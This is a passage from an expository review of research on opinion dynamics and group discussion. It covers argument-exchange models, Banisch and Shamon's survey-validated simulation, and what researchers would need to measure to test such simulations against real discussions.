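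A central person can outweigh this advantage, as the last two rows show. But centrality doesn't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no reliable improvement, because everyone in their groups was equally visible. Their groups were also far smaller, and a modest improvement in a small group's average is hard to detect because a few extreme answers can shift it.

The results from the partisan groups don't necessarily contradict the model by Stein, Cruz and colleagues, in which strong homophily could do harm when agents exchanged a lot of evidence. The partisan groups exchanged numbers rather than arguments chosen to suit their side, and each had some members with more accurate answers who could pull the others towards the truth. The experiment shows that talking only to one's own side needn't make people less accurate, but it didn't test what would happen if the same people spent an hour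 trading their best arguments.

### Fitting an argument model to measured opinions

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, compared a model with data on both individuals and the whole population. The data came from a survey experiment that measured people's opinions on six technologies for producing electricity and how arguments changed them. Banisch and Shamon had already used the individual changes to estimate how strongly people favour arguments that fit their current view. They then tested whether a simulated population with this bias would have the same distribution of opinions as the people in the survey.

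Their model adds two things to Mäs and Flache's. Biased processing makes agents less likely to accept arguments against their current view. Agents also hear random, balanced arguments from a source other than their peers.

The simulated distributions matched the surveyed ones closely when the bias was moderate and outside arguments influenced agents about as much as other agents did. The bias that gave a good match was also compatible with the bias estimated from individual changes of opinion. This second comparison is a demanding check, because a model with false assumptions about how people react to arguments could easily reproduce the overall distribution.

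The check gives much more support to the assumption about how people respond to arguments than to the assumptions about who talks to whom or what they say. The survey experiment presented arguments to people, so it couldn't show which ones they would have passed on to a friend. Banisch and Shamon estimated the balance between peers and outside sources by matching the distribution of opinions, not by observing conversations. A population that started with varied opinions and rarely discussed electricity might have a similar distribution.

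Banisch and Shamon note that models can predict different effects for algorithms that mostly show people like-minded content, depending on whether agents exchange arguments or move away from opinions they dislike. Both kinds of model can explain how a population becomes divided, so researchers can't tell from the division alone which kind to trust when a platform considers changing its algorithm.

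### From a possible mechanism to its size

The simulations are strongest as what philosophers call "how-possibly" explanations, which are accounts of how something could happen. For example, Assaad and Hahn's simulations of impact sharers show that disagreement can last even when nobody lies, forgets or distrusts anyone else. But the simulations don't estimate how much real disagreement comes from people sharing only their best arguments.

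Even a well-supported mechanism can have very different effects in different settings. Groups with scattered facts succeeded 18% of the time in the student election and 32.6% of the time in Córdova and colleagues' hiring task. A simulation can reproduce either figure if the modeller chooses a suitable number of facts, length of discussion and chance of speaking. Such a match is weak evidence for the model unless researchers measure these quantities independently.

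To connect a simulation to a real discussion, researchers would need to measure:

- which facts each person knows at the start, and which they hear later
- which fact each person mentions at each turn, out of all those they could have mentioned, so that one can estimate how the choice depends on the fact's strength, the side it supports, how recently the person heard it and how many others know it
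- each person's degree of belief before and after every new fact, with the order of the facts varied between groups
- who hears whom, and whether people change their contacts as their beliefs change
- how many messages fit into the time available

Researchers could estimate a sharing rule and an updating rule from some of the groups, then use a simulation to predict how the other groups will perform. Who knows a fact should vary independently of which side it supports, so that all four rows of the earlier table occur. Imel and colleagues built tasks of this kind for language models, and a similar design would work with people.

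The best test would be to change one condition and see whether the simulation predicts the result. Suppose student-election groups could exchange 80 messages instead of 40. If they shared at random, they would hear about 44% of the unshared facts instead of 26%. Impact sharers who all favoured B would still hear none. People who discount facts that contradict their first choice might hear many more facts and still choose B.
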